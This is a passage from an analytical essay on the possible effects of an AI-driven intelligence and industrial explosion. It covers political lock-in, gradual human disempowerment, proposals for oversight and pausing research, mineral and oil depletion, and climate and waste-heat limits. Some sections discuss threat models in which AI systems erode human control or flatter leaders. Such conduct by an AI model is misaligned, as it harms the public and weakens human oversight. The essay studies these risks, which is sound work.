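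This is a good reply about what happens after an explosion, but the objection still has force while the explosion lasts. MacAskill expects new weapons and persuasive new ideologies to threaten whoever is in power during those years. He thinks the threat would give rulers a reason to build surveillance and other means of securing their position. The turmoil could bring down many rulers, but the one who remained when it ended would have much better tools for staying in power than any earlier ruler.

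MacAskill also argues that a ruler doesn't need permanent control at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their position for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and some simple arithmetic shows why it is powerful. If the regime has a 95% chance of surviving each term, its chance of surviving twenty terms is

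$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

Twenty terms of ten years each would last two centuries, but if each term after the first were twice as long as the one before, they would last about ten million years. The larger figure depends on the doubling, which implies that the regime's annual risk of falling halves with every term.

No government has ever managed to keep halving its risk of losing power. MacAskill gives many examples of rulers who tried to entrench themselves, and a few succeeded in destroying their opponents. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and Pol Pot's less than four. This history is strong evidence that powerful people will try to lock in their rule, but it gives no evidence that they can keep reducing the risk of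 losing it in this way, so that part of the case rests entirely on what future technology might do.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He offers this as a personal view and says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen.

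### Giving up control step by step

People could also lose the power to correct mistakes without an intelligence explosion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. A company that needs staff and customers has to take some notice of what they want. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

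If AI could do people's work better and more cheaply, firms and governments would need people less. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People would earn less from work and have less to spend, so what they wanted would matter less to producers. Governments that raised most of their taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue, which can often ignore their people.

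Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. If protests followed, a government with automated police and surveillance could stop them early. Even the worst regimes of the past needed enough living, working people to keep going, which limited the harm they could do, but systems that ran on AI would not have that limit.

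Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder form, people might live comfortably on government payments while AI systems made most of the decisions, and the economic figures might look excellent. In the severe form, people would be unable to afford land, energy or other basic resources because AI systems outbid them. The milder form is dangerous because it would give few people a reason to object while objections could still change the outcome.

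Earlier handovers of work to machines have mostly been reversible because people kept the skills and institutions they needed to take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in those skills as soon as they believe AI will make them worthless, possibly years before it does. If young people no longer train as engineers, judges or officers, a later generation that wanted to take back control would first have to rebuild those professions.

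*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could instead set off strikes, bans or an economic crisis that halted AI development while voters still had influence. The comparison with oil states is also less gloomy than it sounds, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that are strong before the money arrives can survive it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the pressures exist and point in the same direction, but a weaker case that nobody could stop them.

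If Kulveit and colleagues are right, slowing AI progress would not be enough by itself. People would have more time to notice what was happening, but competition would still push them to hand over one task after another to AI. The researchers suggest some countermeasures but stress that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Leaving the repairs to superintelligence

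An optimist might argue that alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, is the only one of these problems that needs attention now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligent AI would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one would be better than anyone alive today at undoing the mistakes people made along the way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. Spending heavily on searching for drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late. But other problems will come before the superintelligence that is supposed to solve them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company. When superintelligence arrived, it would belong to that group, and no one else could ask it to restore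 the balance of power.

Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may still apply when states can build armies of drones. The people in office when superintelligence arrives will have won their positions earlier, and replacing them can take months or years.

The best opportunity to agree on sharing the benefits of superintelligence may exist only while nobody knows who will develop it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever develops it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% share has the same expected size as a 20% chance of winning everything, but it is worth more because the first fifth of an enormous economy makes far more difference to people's lives than the last fifth. Once one side has won, it no longer has a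 reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very challenging.

Aligned superintelligence might also fail to help because leaders can ignore good advice, as they do now, and may prefer systems that flatter them. Developers could build AI that helps a politician pursue narrow self-interest, or AI that refuses to do so.

Superintelligent AI would probably make it easier to fix a badly designed tax, a polluted river or a foolish technical standard, as long as somebody was still willing and able to ask for the repair. Relying on AI to repair mistakes fails when the mistake is about who gives the AI its instructions, because the people who benefited from the mistake would control the only tool that could undo it.

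### Acting before the window closes

Chan and colleagues end their paper with a warning: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." They reason that AI would then advance faster than governments normally make policy, so governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the senior AI company staff among them did not commit their employers to anything.

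One proposal sets three priorities for policymakers, the first of which is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast it is advancing and which incidents have occurred. They could also place independent auditors inside the companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants.

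Policymakers should also develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest making further development conditional on safety measures, limiting how fast capabilities can advance, and preparing to pause particular research projects in data centres. Countries would need ways to verify one another's compliance, since each would otherwise fear that its rivals were secretly racing ahead.

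The remaining priority is to help society adapt. Officials could learn to use AI safely at work and write emergency plans for a loss of control over AI or a collapse in employment. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society to have AI tools good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Of all their proposals, the one for these tools responds most directly to the fear that a few people will make all later decisions.

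Some of these powers could cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours. A power to pause research should therefore come with limits on who can use it and for how long.

Governments would also have to recognise when to act, and Chan and colleagues concede that an explosion is tricky to define precisely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's slightly different measure, the share of research that Claude leads, had already reached 26% in August 2026. If that share is still rising quickly, a government that started drafting rules at 50% would probably finish them too late.

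MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that waiting for certainty before preparing is like waiting for smoke before buying home insurance. They add that much of the preparation would do little harm if no intelligence explosion happened. That is true of emergency plans, reporting rules and negotiations over who would share the gains, but stopping research could keep someone from being cured. Governments therefore need stronger evidence to use the power to pause research than to create it.

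## Whether automated industry would run out of minerals and fuels

Depletion is easier to estimate than a loss of political control, because geologists have measured much of what is in the ground. Estimating it involves choosing a growth rate for industry, calculating how much material that growth would need in total, comparing that amount with what people could extract, and asking what could replace the material if it ran short.

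Fast growth changes the second step more than most people expect. If mining grows in proportion to industry, at a rate $g$, then a stock $S$ that miners now extract at $E$ a year lasts for

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gS}{E}\right)$$

years. Miners produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and the deposits they could profitably mine today hold about 980 million tonnes. At today's pace that copper would last 43 years. If mining doubled every year, it would last five. Five times as much copper would last more than 200 years at today's pace, but only a little over seven if mining doubled every year.

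### Reserves and resources

The 980 million tonnes are reserves, which the United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines as the part of a known deposit that companies could extract economically at the time of the estimate. Resources are a much larger category that includes deposits nobody can yet mine at a profit and deposits that geologists have not found but have reason to expect.

Reserves are a kind of working inventory. A mining company has little reason to pay for drilling to prove that ore exists if it won't need that ore for fifty years, so reserves tend to grow as people use them. The world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves in 1970. Miners have produced 712 million tonnes since then, and reserves are now 3.5 times as large as in 1970. Dividing reserves by annual production in 1970 would have badly underestimated how long copper would last.

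Resources are therefore the better figure to compare with decades of growth. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, puts the copper left in identified deposits at 1.5 billion tonnes and in undiscovered ones at 3.5 billion, both as of 2015. But the undiscovered copper is inferred from geology, and companies would still have to find the deposits and open the mines. They had half a century to replace the reserves of 1970, but would have only about five years to replace today's if mining doubled every year.

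### How fast industry could copy itself

The most detailed estimate of the growth rate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work people do now and that technology otherwise stays the same. Growth then depends on how quickly factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

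An imaginary factory shows how the calculation works. Suppose it makes everything needed to build another factory like it, and its output is worth $1 million a year. Materials and power take $400,000 of that, and replacing worn-out equipment takes another $100,000. If the factory cost $1 million to build and its owners reinvest the remaining $500,000, it grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. In general,

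$$g = \frac{1 - m - w}{c}$$

where $m$ is the materials and power used for each dollar of yearly output, $w$ is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and $c$ is the value of the equipment needed to produce that output. The doubling time is about $0.69/g$, which here comes to 1.4 years.

A real economy has many industries that depend on one another. The American government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each one holds. Binder uses tables with 398 industries, so each of the three numbers becomes a grid and the equation becomes

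$$(I - M - W)\,x = g\,C\,x$$

Here $x$ lists the output of every industry, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which takes the place of the 1 in the simpler equation. The solution gives the highest growth rate the whole system can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. That mix is very different from the American economy's. Machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1.1%, and construction makes up almost 20% instead of under 5%.

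Binder then adds factors that would slow growth. The table gives his growth rates for factories that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, as in wartime, and for factories that never stop.

| Included so far | Wartime operation (per year) | No stops (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled capital costs for mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
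| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If owners reinvest all output, it doubles every 1.2 years under wartime operation and every nine months under nonstop operation. If people consume part of it, those doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and roughly half as long to double again. The third part shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by dropping offices and other things that only human workers need, and by reviving older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Binder has not recalculated depletion for these faster rates.

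Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer by simpler means in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they held, which suggests that capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Good AI management could shorten that to a year or less. They also estimate that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. The need for new factories and the cost of rushing would lengthen this to a year or two, and cheap AI labour would then shorten it to about a year.

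The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first method, and both estimates start from American data on the value of capital and what it produces. Binder's calculation is still a good guide to what existing machinery could do if it needed no workers, but it doesn't show whether that will ever happen. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly complained that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals little about how likely it is.

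The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth very slowly. They argue that the tasks people still do are "weak links" that limit output even after machines have taken over most other tasks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that workers can retrain and move quickly. If he is even roughly right, weak links would not prevent depletion, because copper and oil would run short well before the economy had grown twentyfold.

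### Copper and falling ore grades

Copper is the bulk metal most likely to run short. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings and equipment. On that assumption, doubling the world's capital would require another 800 million tonnes, as would each further addition of capital equal to today's.

Miners would have to get that copper from poorer ore. In 1900 they dug ore that was about 2% copper, so a tonne of metal took 50 tonnes of rock. Today the average is about 0.5%, so a tonne takes 200. Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of copper rises in proportion to the rock, so halving the ore's copper content doubles the equipment. This is a compromise between two published results. A study of 34 metals found a smaller increase across the whole supply chain, because smelters receive the same concentrate however poor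 the original ore was. Another study, of mining and milling alone, found a larger one, because poor ore also has to be ground finer.

The next table puts his grades and costs beside the amounts of new copper that his assumption implies.

| Size of economy | New copper needed | Comparison with known and expected deposits | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
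| 2 times today's | 800 million tonnes | Less than today's reserves | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times | 3,200 million tonnes | All identified deposits and about half the undiscovered ones | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 million tonnes | More than all deposits combined | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The multiplier of 3.3 in the last row is too low. A tenfold economy built like today's would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, but Flanagan puts identified and undiscovered deposits at only 5 billion, so some of that metal may not exist. Binder warns that his extrapolation probably breaks down around this point. The amount of new copper needed also depends heavily on his assumption about old copper. If only two thirds of the copper people have mined were still in use, a tenfold economy would need 4.8 billion tonnes, nearly everything geologists expect to exist on land.

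In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper occur in two forms. Some of the metal is in distinct mineral grains, which a mill can crush and separate from the rest of the rock. Far more of it is scattered atom by atom through ordinary silicate rock, and extracting it means chemically destroying the rock. Little lies in between, so once miners exhausted the first form, the energy needed per tonne would jump by an estimated factor of 100 to 1,000.

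This jump is called the mineralogical barrier, and for copper it is probably at an ore grade of about 0.1%. Conventional mills stop being practical at about 0.2%, so the 0.15% ore in Binder's tenfold case is too poor for them. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier.

Costlier copper would barely slow economic growth. In Binder's model, multiplying the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc by 20 lowers the growth rate from 0.788 to 0.751 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about two weeks. The effect is small because all mining together is about 1% of output in the model.

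Binder presents this as evidence that scarcity would not stop growth, and it is good evidence for that, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants some of the good ore to remain. If copper were a large expense, rising prices would slow industry while rich deposits were still in the ground. Copper is a small expense, so an automated economy could use up those deposits within a few doublings with little effect on its growth.

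Rarer elements could cause trouble sooner. Dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures, makes up a small fraction of the rare earth ores it comes from, so each extra tonne means mining 50 to 100 tonnes of material that few people want. Miners produce only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, and one common type of hydrogen plant can't work without it. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the size of today's, producing a tonne of either element would take seven times as much capital as it does now. Manufacturers can avoid both elements, though magnets without rare earths are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure.

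Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to run out before raw materials do. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power $10^{14}$ humanoid robots, if the robots were as efficient as human bodies. But if each robot contained one kilogram of copper, they would need 100 billion tonnes in total, twenty times as much as all the deposits Flanagan counts. Energy is the tighter limit only if builders can make robots almost entirely from common elements. Living bodies show that such machines can exist, but nobody knows how to build them.

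More metal lies on the deep seabed and beyond the Earth. Nodules in one part of the Pacific hold about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land. They also hold 230 million tonnes of copper, but that would cover only about a quarter of one doubling.

### Oil and what could replace it

Oil is a different problem because people burn it. Binder estimates that people have extracted 1,572 billion barrels so far and could still recover about 1,500 billion. He estimates that a third of the oil burned so far, about 500 billion barrels, was used to make the buildings and equipment that exist today. The rest was used for transport, heating and other everyday purposes.

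Doubling the economy would take another 500 billion barrels of oil for new capital, plus whatever people burned in the meantime. Binder puts the total at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, which is feasible but expensive. Onshore wells in the Middle East break even at about $27 a barrel, North American shale at $55, oil sands at $65 and Arctic fields at $90, so extra oil would tend to come from more expensive sources. The capital needed per barrel would roughly double.

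An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, more than is left. Kerogen shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, which would put an economy of that size at the limit of what is geologically possible. Binder rules out an oil-based economy ten times as large.

In the main essay he estimates that oil would run out once the economy reached about four times its present size, but in the appendix he puts the limit at about twice. The higher figure seems to count only the oil used to build new capital, since adding three more economies at 500 billion barrels each would use up exactly the 1,500 billion. With everyday uses included, his numbers imply a limit of about two and a half to three and a half times today's economy. On his timetable, industry would reach that size within about six years of full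 automation.

The weakest part of this argument is the estimate that a third of past oil went into today's capital. Binder derives it from the share of income that countries invest and a guess that building things takes more energy than other activities. He also says that the appendices, which contain the copper and oil estimates, were written with heavy help from AI and are less polished than the main text. But the conclusion about a fivefold economy would hold even if the one-third estimate were fairly far off. On that estimate, the new capital alone would take 2,000 billion barrels, and the estimate would have to be too high by at least a quarter for the remaining oil to cover even that.

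Gas and coal would last longer. People have used only 16% of the recoverable gas, and Binder thinks a shortage would begin to constrain the economy once it grew to about eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support a capital stock many times today's, but burning it would badly damage the climate long before it ran out.

An automated economy could run on electricity instead. To model this, Binder removes coal, oil and gas from every industry's purchases and replaces three units of fuel energy with one of electricity, because electric motors waste much less than engines do. Electricity demand then rises by 42%. These are his growth rates for wartime operation, before construction delays and with everything reinvested:

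| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

Each row is for a grid that runs entirely on one source and leaves out extra transmission lines and backup, so a real grid would perform differently. The table is still fairly convincing evidence that losing oil would slow an industrial explosion without ending it, because the economy doubles in under two years even in the slowest case. But batteries, motors and power lines use a lot of metal, so replacing oil would increase demand for copper.

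### Whether there is always a substitute

People have predicted shortages many times and have usually been wrong. In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources cheap. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bet on $200 worth of each. Ehrlich would win if the five metals together cost more in 1990, after inflation. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

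Simon's explanation was that high prices lead people to look for new deposits, better methods and other materials. The history of copper fits this well, since miners now work with ore a quarter as rich as in 1900 and copper is still an everyday metal. The bet itself is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because metal prices swing widely over a decade for reasons that have little to do with how much is in the ground. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski replayed it over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

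Economic theory supports a more careful kind of optimism. In 1974, Robert Solow asked whether a society could live forever on a finite stock of some resource without inventing anything. Let output be

$$Y = K^{a}R^{b}$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines and buildings and $R$ is the amount of the resource used each year. Solow showed that if $a$ is larger than $b$, people can use less of the resource each year, make up for it with more capital, and never have to consume less. John Hartwick added a rule for doing this in 1977: invest all the income that comes from the resource's scarcity in capital that lasts.

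The result depends on that formula, in which enough machinery can make a single barrel or tonne produce any amount of output. Suppose instead that a tonne can never yield more than $h$ units of output, however much machinery people add. A stock of $S$ tonnes can then yield at most $hS$ units in total, and if the resource is essential, consumption must eventually fall. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Solow's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, and any constant elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output per tonne.

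Ecological economists think that natural resources often set limits on production that more labor and capital cannot overcome. Herman Daly compared the optimists to someone who hopes to bake a bigger cake with more cooks and a larger kitchen but no more flour. The clearest case is phosphorus, which every living cell needs. Farmers can waste less of it and recycle more, but no other element can replace it. Much of what ecosystems do also has no substitute, so many ecological economists want some natural capital preserved, whatever people might build with the proceeds from using it up.

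How much a shortage would matter varies by material, depending on whether something else can serve the same purpose. Copper is often used to carry current, which aluminium can also do. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, which limits the harm a copper shortage could do. Oil is used mostly for energy, which sunlight and uranium can also supply. Phosphorus is different because living things need that particular element.

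Solow and Hartwick showed that consumption can hold steady on a shrinking supply of a resource, but not that production can double every year, as an industrial explosion would require. Their model also fits fuel better than metal, because people can recycle metal. Recycling can supply an economy of a fixed size for a very long time, but not one that keeps doubling, since each doubling needs as much new metal as all the previous growth combined.

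The main reason to doubt that the past is a good guide is that demand could grow much faster. Suppose an industry takes ten years to redesign its products to use less of a metal. If demand for the metal doubles every 25 years, it rises by about a third in that time. If demand doubles every year, it rises about a thousandfold. AI might do the redesign in months, and the aluminium motor already exists. But switching also requires new smelters and power plants, which take time and energy to build.

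### Fuel for rebuilding after a collapse

Using up the most accessible fuels could also harm people rebuilding after a collapse of civilisation. Britain industrialised with coal that people could reach with picks, shovels and simple pumps, and used it to make iron, bricks and glass. Engineers now reach deeper fuels with machines that only an industrial society can make. If survivors lost those machines and the shallow fuel was gone, they might be unable to industrialise again. The astronomer Fred Hoyle called industrial civilisation "a one-shot affair" when he made this argument in 1964.

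Coal matters more here than oil because industry ran on it first. The world's total supply is misleading, since Binder puts recoverable coal at more than 10,000 billion tonnes but only 1,055 billion of that are proved reserves. For gas, he estimates that each addition of one present-day economy would use about twice the amount embodied in today's capital. At the same ratio for coal, a fivefold economy would burn about 1,040 billion tonnes, or nearly all of today's proved reserves. Companies would mine the cheapest coal first. Surface mines in Wyoming and Montana produce it at $11 a short ton, while underground mines in Appalachia need more than $60. The cheapest seams include many that a society without engines could reach.

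Several writers doubt that this would prevent recovery. Lewis Dartnell, who has written about rebuilding technology from scratch, thinks an industrial revolution without fossil fuels would be difficult but possibly feasible. Wood can be made into charcoal, which Brazilian ironworks still use in place of coal, and rivers and wind can drive generators. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* that survivors, unlike the first industrial societies, would find refined metal in the ruins and would already know that electricity, engines and germs exist.

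In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill writes that humanity would probably recover from a collapse. But he thinks the loss of easily accessible coal is a real threat to recovery, and that this is one reason to leave the coal in the ground.

Ord's point about the ruins would apply even more strongly after an industrial explosion, which would leave behind far more steel, copper and aluminium than exists above ground today. It would also leave survivors with less fuel. Charcoal could probably support a small iron industry, but it is uncertain whether it could support anything like the growth of nineteenth-century Britain, because forests grow back slowly and compete with farms for land.

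The danger would also arise only if industry burned most of the shallow coal, then collapsed so completely that no working solar panels, dams or reactors were left, yet enough people survived to rebuild. That seems unlikely, but the loss of the coal would be permanent on any human timescale, since new coal takes millions of years to form. It could also be avoided without giving up growth. On Binder's figures for 2030, an automated economy that ran on nuclear or solar power from the start could leave the coal in the ground, though each doubling would take six to eight months longer.

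## What rapid industrial growth would do to climate, land and species

When copper or oil runs short, its price rises and pushes people towards aluminium or electricity. Pollution doesn't limit itself in this way, because a factory's owners pay little for the damage unless a government makes them. An industrial explosion could therefore do great harm to the climate and other species while there was still plenty left to mine.

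Carbon dioxide would probably be the first problem. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, estimated in late 2025 that people could emit about 1,050 billion tonnes more and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Fossil fuels release about 38 billion tonnes a year, so that allowance would last 28 years at today's rate. If emissions doubled every 1.2 to 2.2 years, as output does in Binder's automated economy, the allowance would last five to seven years.

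Running out of oil would not end fossil fuel emissions, because companies can already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, as a reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* points out. An economy that burned a trillion tonnes of coal while growing to five times its present size would release more than two trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) central estimate, that would warm the planet by about another degree.

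### Waste heat

Nuclear power would avoid the carbon emissions, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. Reactors add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate faster.

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is

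$$\frac{20 \times 10^{12}\ \text{W}}{5.1 \times 10^{14}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 0.039\ \text{W/m}^2$$

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so today's waste heat is trivial. A hundred times as much would be 3.9 watts per square metre, which is close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The resulting warming follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature:

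$$\Delta T = 255\left[\left(1 + \frac{F}{238}\right)^{1/4} - 1\right]$$

Here $F$ is the waste heat per square metre, and 255 is the temperature in kelvin at which the Earth now radiates. The table assumes that energy use doubles every 1.2 to 2.2 years and that all the energy comes from nuclear fission or fusion.

| Energy use | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming before feedbacks | Time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
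| 10 times today's | 0.4 | 0.1°C | 4 to 7 years |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 1°C | 8 to 15 years |
| 1,000 times | 39 | 10°C | 12 to 22 years |
| 4,300 times | 170 | 37°C | 14 to 27 years |

Feedbacks make the real warming larger. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the surface by about 3°C, roughly three times the figure in the table. Feedbacks would probably amplify the warming from reactor heat by a similar factor.

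A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. Binder expects energy production to start slowly, so the increase would probably take a little longer than the table shows, at 12 to 16 years. The oceans would delay much of the warming for decades, so people would reach a hundred times today's energy use before they felt most of it. One more doubling would then add another 3.9 watts within a year or two.

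The last row is an extreme case from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would warm the Earth by about 25°C. The formula above gives 27°C for half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and 37°C for half of all that arrives, so both figures support their claim of "tens of degrees". They also suggest that industry might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their mass in under a week. If energy use doubled every week, it would grow a hundredfold in less than two months.

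If machines did the same work with a tenth of the energy, the economy could double another 3.3 times before it produced the same heat, a delay of only four to seven years. In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues that efficiency doesn't help at all, because people respond to cheaper computing by using more of it. Waste heat would still be a small problem after a tenfold expansion, which is explosive growth by any ordinary standard, so he goes too far in concluding that thermodynamics rules out explosive growth. He gives no figures to support that conclusion.

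It is harder to say why anyone would want a hundred times as much energy. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take a little over ten times today's physical output. If energy use grew by the same factor, the waste heat would cause about 0.3°C of warming, including feedbacks. Energy use would have to double about three more times before heat became a serious danger. The desire for human comfort alone might not drive growth that far, but an arms race or demand for computing might.

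Estimates of the heat from computing vary enormously. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) considers 100 million AI systems that each use a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Together they would produce about as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun, which the paper offers as a reason to doubt that such AI will arrive soon. But Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers. At a gigawatt each, these would use a thousand times as much energy as humanity does now, so one of the two estimates is badly wrong, probably the gigawatt per system.

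The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) describes a calculation by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith in which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The calculation has energy use growing 15% a year until it is about 22,000 times higher. However, 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity use in data centres, while the 22,000-fold increase is measured from all the energy humanity uses. Data centres growing at that rate from their own much smaller base would need a little over a century to reach the same level, though the planet would become uninhabitable long before it boiled. The example shows how easily an exponential forecast goes wrong when it applies the growth rate of one quantity to the starting level of another.

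### The land that solar power needs

Solar panels on Earth add much less heat, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the ground or the sea anyway. Bright desert is an exception, because sand reflects perhaps a third of the sunlight and a panel reflects only about a tenth. In *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (2021), Zhengyao Lu, Benjamin Smith and colleagues simulated covering a fifth of the Sahara with panels. In the simulation, the desert warmed by about 1.5°C and the whole planet by 0.16°C.

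Solar power takes up a lot of space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that humanity could increase its energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. They assume 7.2 million square kilometres of ocean receiving 500 watts of sunlight per square metre, and count all of that light as usable energy. But the sea surface receives about 200 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, and a typical panel turns a fifth of that into electricity. At 40 watts per square metre, the same area would supply about 290 terawatts, or 14 times what people use today.

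Generating a full 2,000 terawatts of electricity would take 50 million square kilometres of solar panels, an area equal to a third of the world's land. If one unit of electricity can do the work of three units of fuel, as Binder assumes, the area falls to about 17 million square kilometres, nearly twice the size of the Sahara, not counting gaps between panels. Better panels could reduce this by half or more. Even so, a hundredfold expansion powered by solar would be among the largest changes people have made to the Earth's surface.

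### What would fade and what would last

Waste heat is the most reversible of these harms. If the reactors shut down, they would stop producing heat almost immediately. The land would then cool quickly, the upper ocean within years or decades, and the deep ocean over centuries.

Carbon dioxide lasts much longer. The IPCC has estimated that 15 to 40% of what people emit stays in the air for more than a thousand years. Machines can remove it, using about two megawatt-hours per tonne. Removing 2,000 billion tonnes would take as much energy as humanity now consumes in 23 years. An economy five times as large could produce that much in under five years, so a rich automated society could plausibly undo the damage. If that society collapsed, the survivors would be left with the carbon dioxide and no means to remove it.

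Even temporary harm can cause permanent loss if species go extinct while it lasts. The IPCC estimates that at 3°C of warming, 3 to 29% of assessed land species would face a very high risk of extinction. A hundredfold rise in nuclear energy would cause roughly that much warming, though brief warming would do less harm than prolonged warming.

### Species and mines

Current losses are serious but hard to count. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, which advises governments on nature, reported in 2019 that about a million species were at risk of extinction. That figure is an extrapolation, because biologists have not named most species. The report also put the extinction rate at tens to hundreds of times the average over the past ten million years. In October 2025, the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature classed 48,646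 species as threatened, out of the 172,620 it had assessed.

Kristen Saban and John Wiens (2025), in *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, studied 912 species that died out over the past 500 years and found that extinctions in many groups peaked about a century ago and then slowed. Most of the losses were on islands, often because people had brought in rats, goats or other invaders, whereas the main threat today is habitat destruction. This is good evidence against simply projecting past extinction rates forward, but it gives little reason to worry less about an industrial explosion, which would destroy habitat much faster than people do now.

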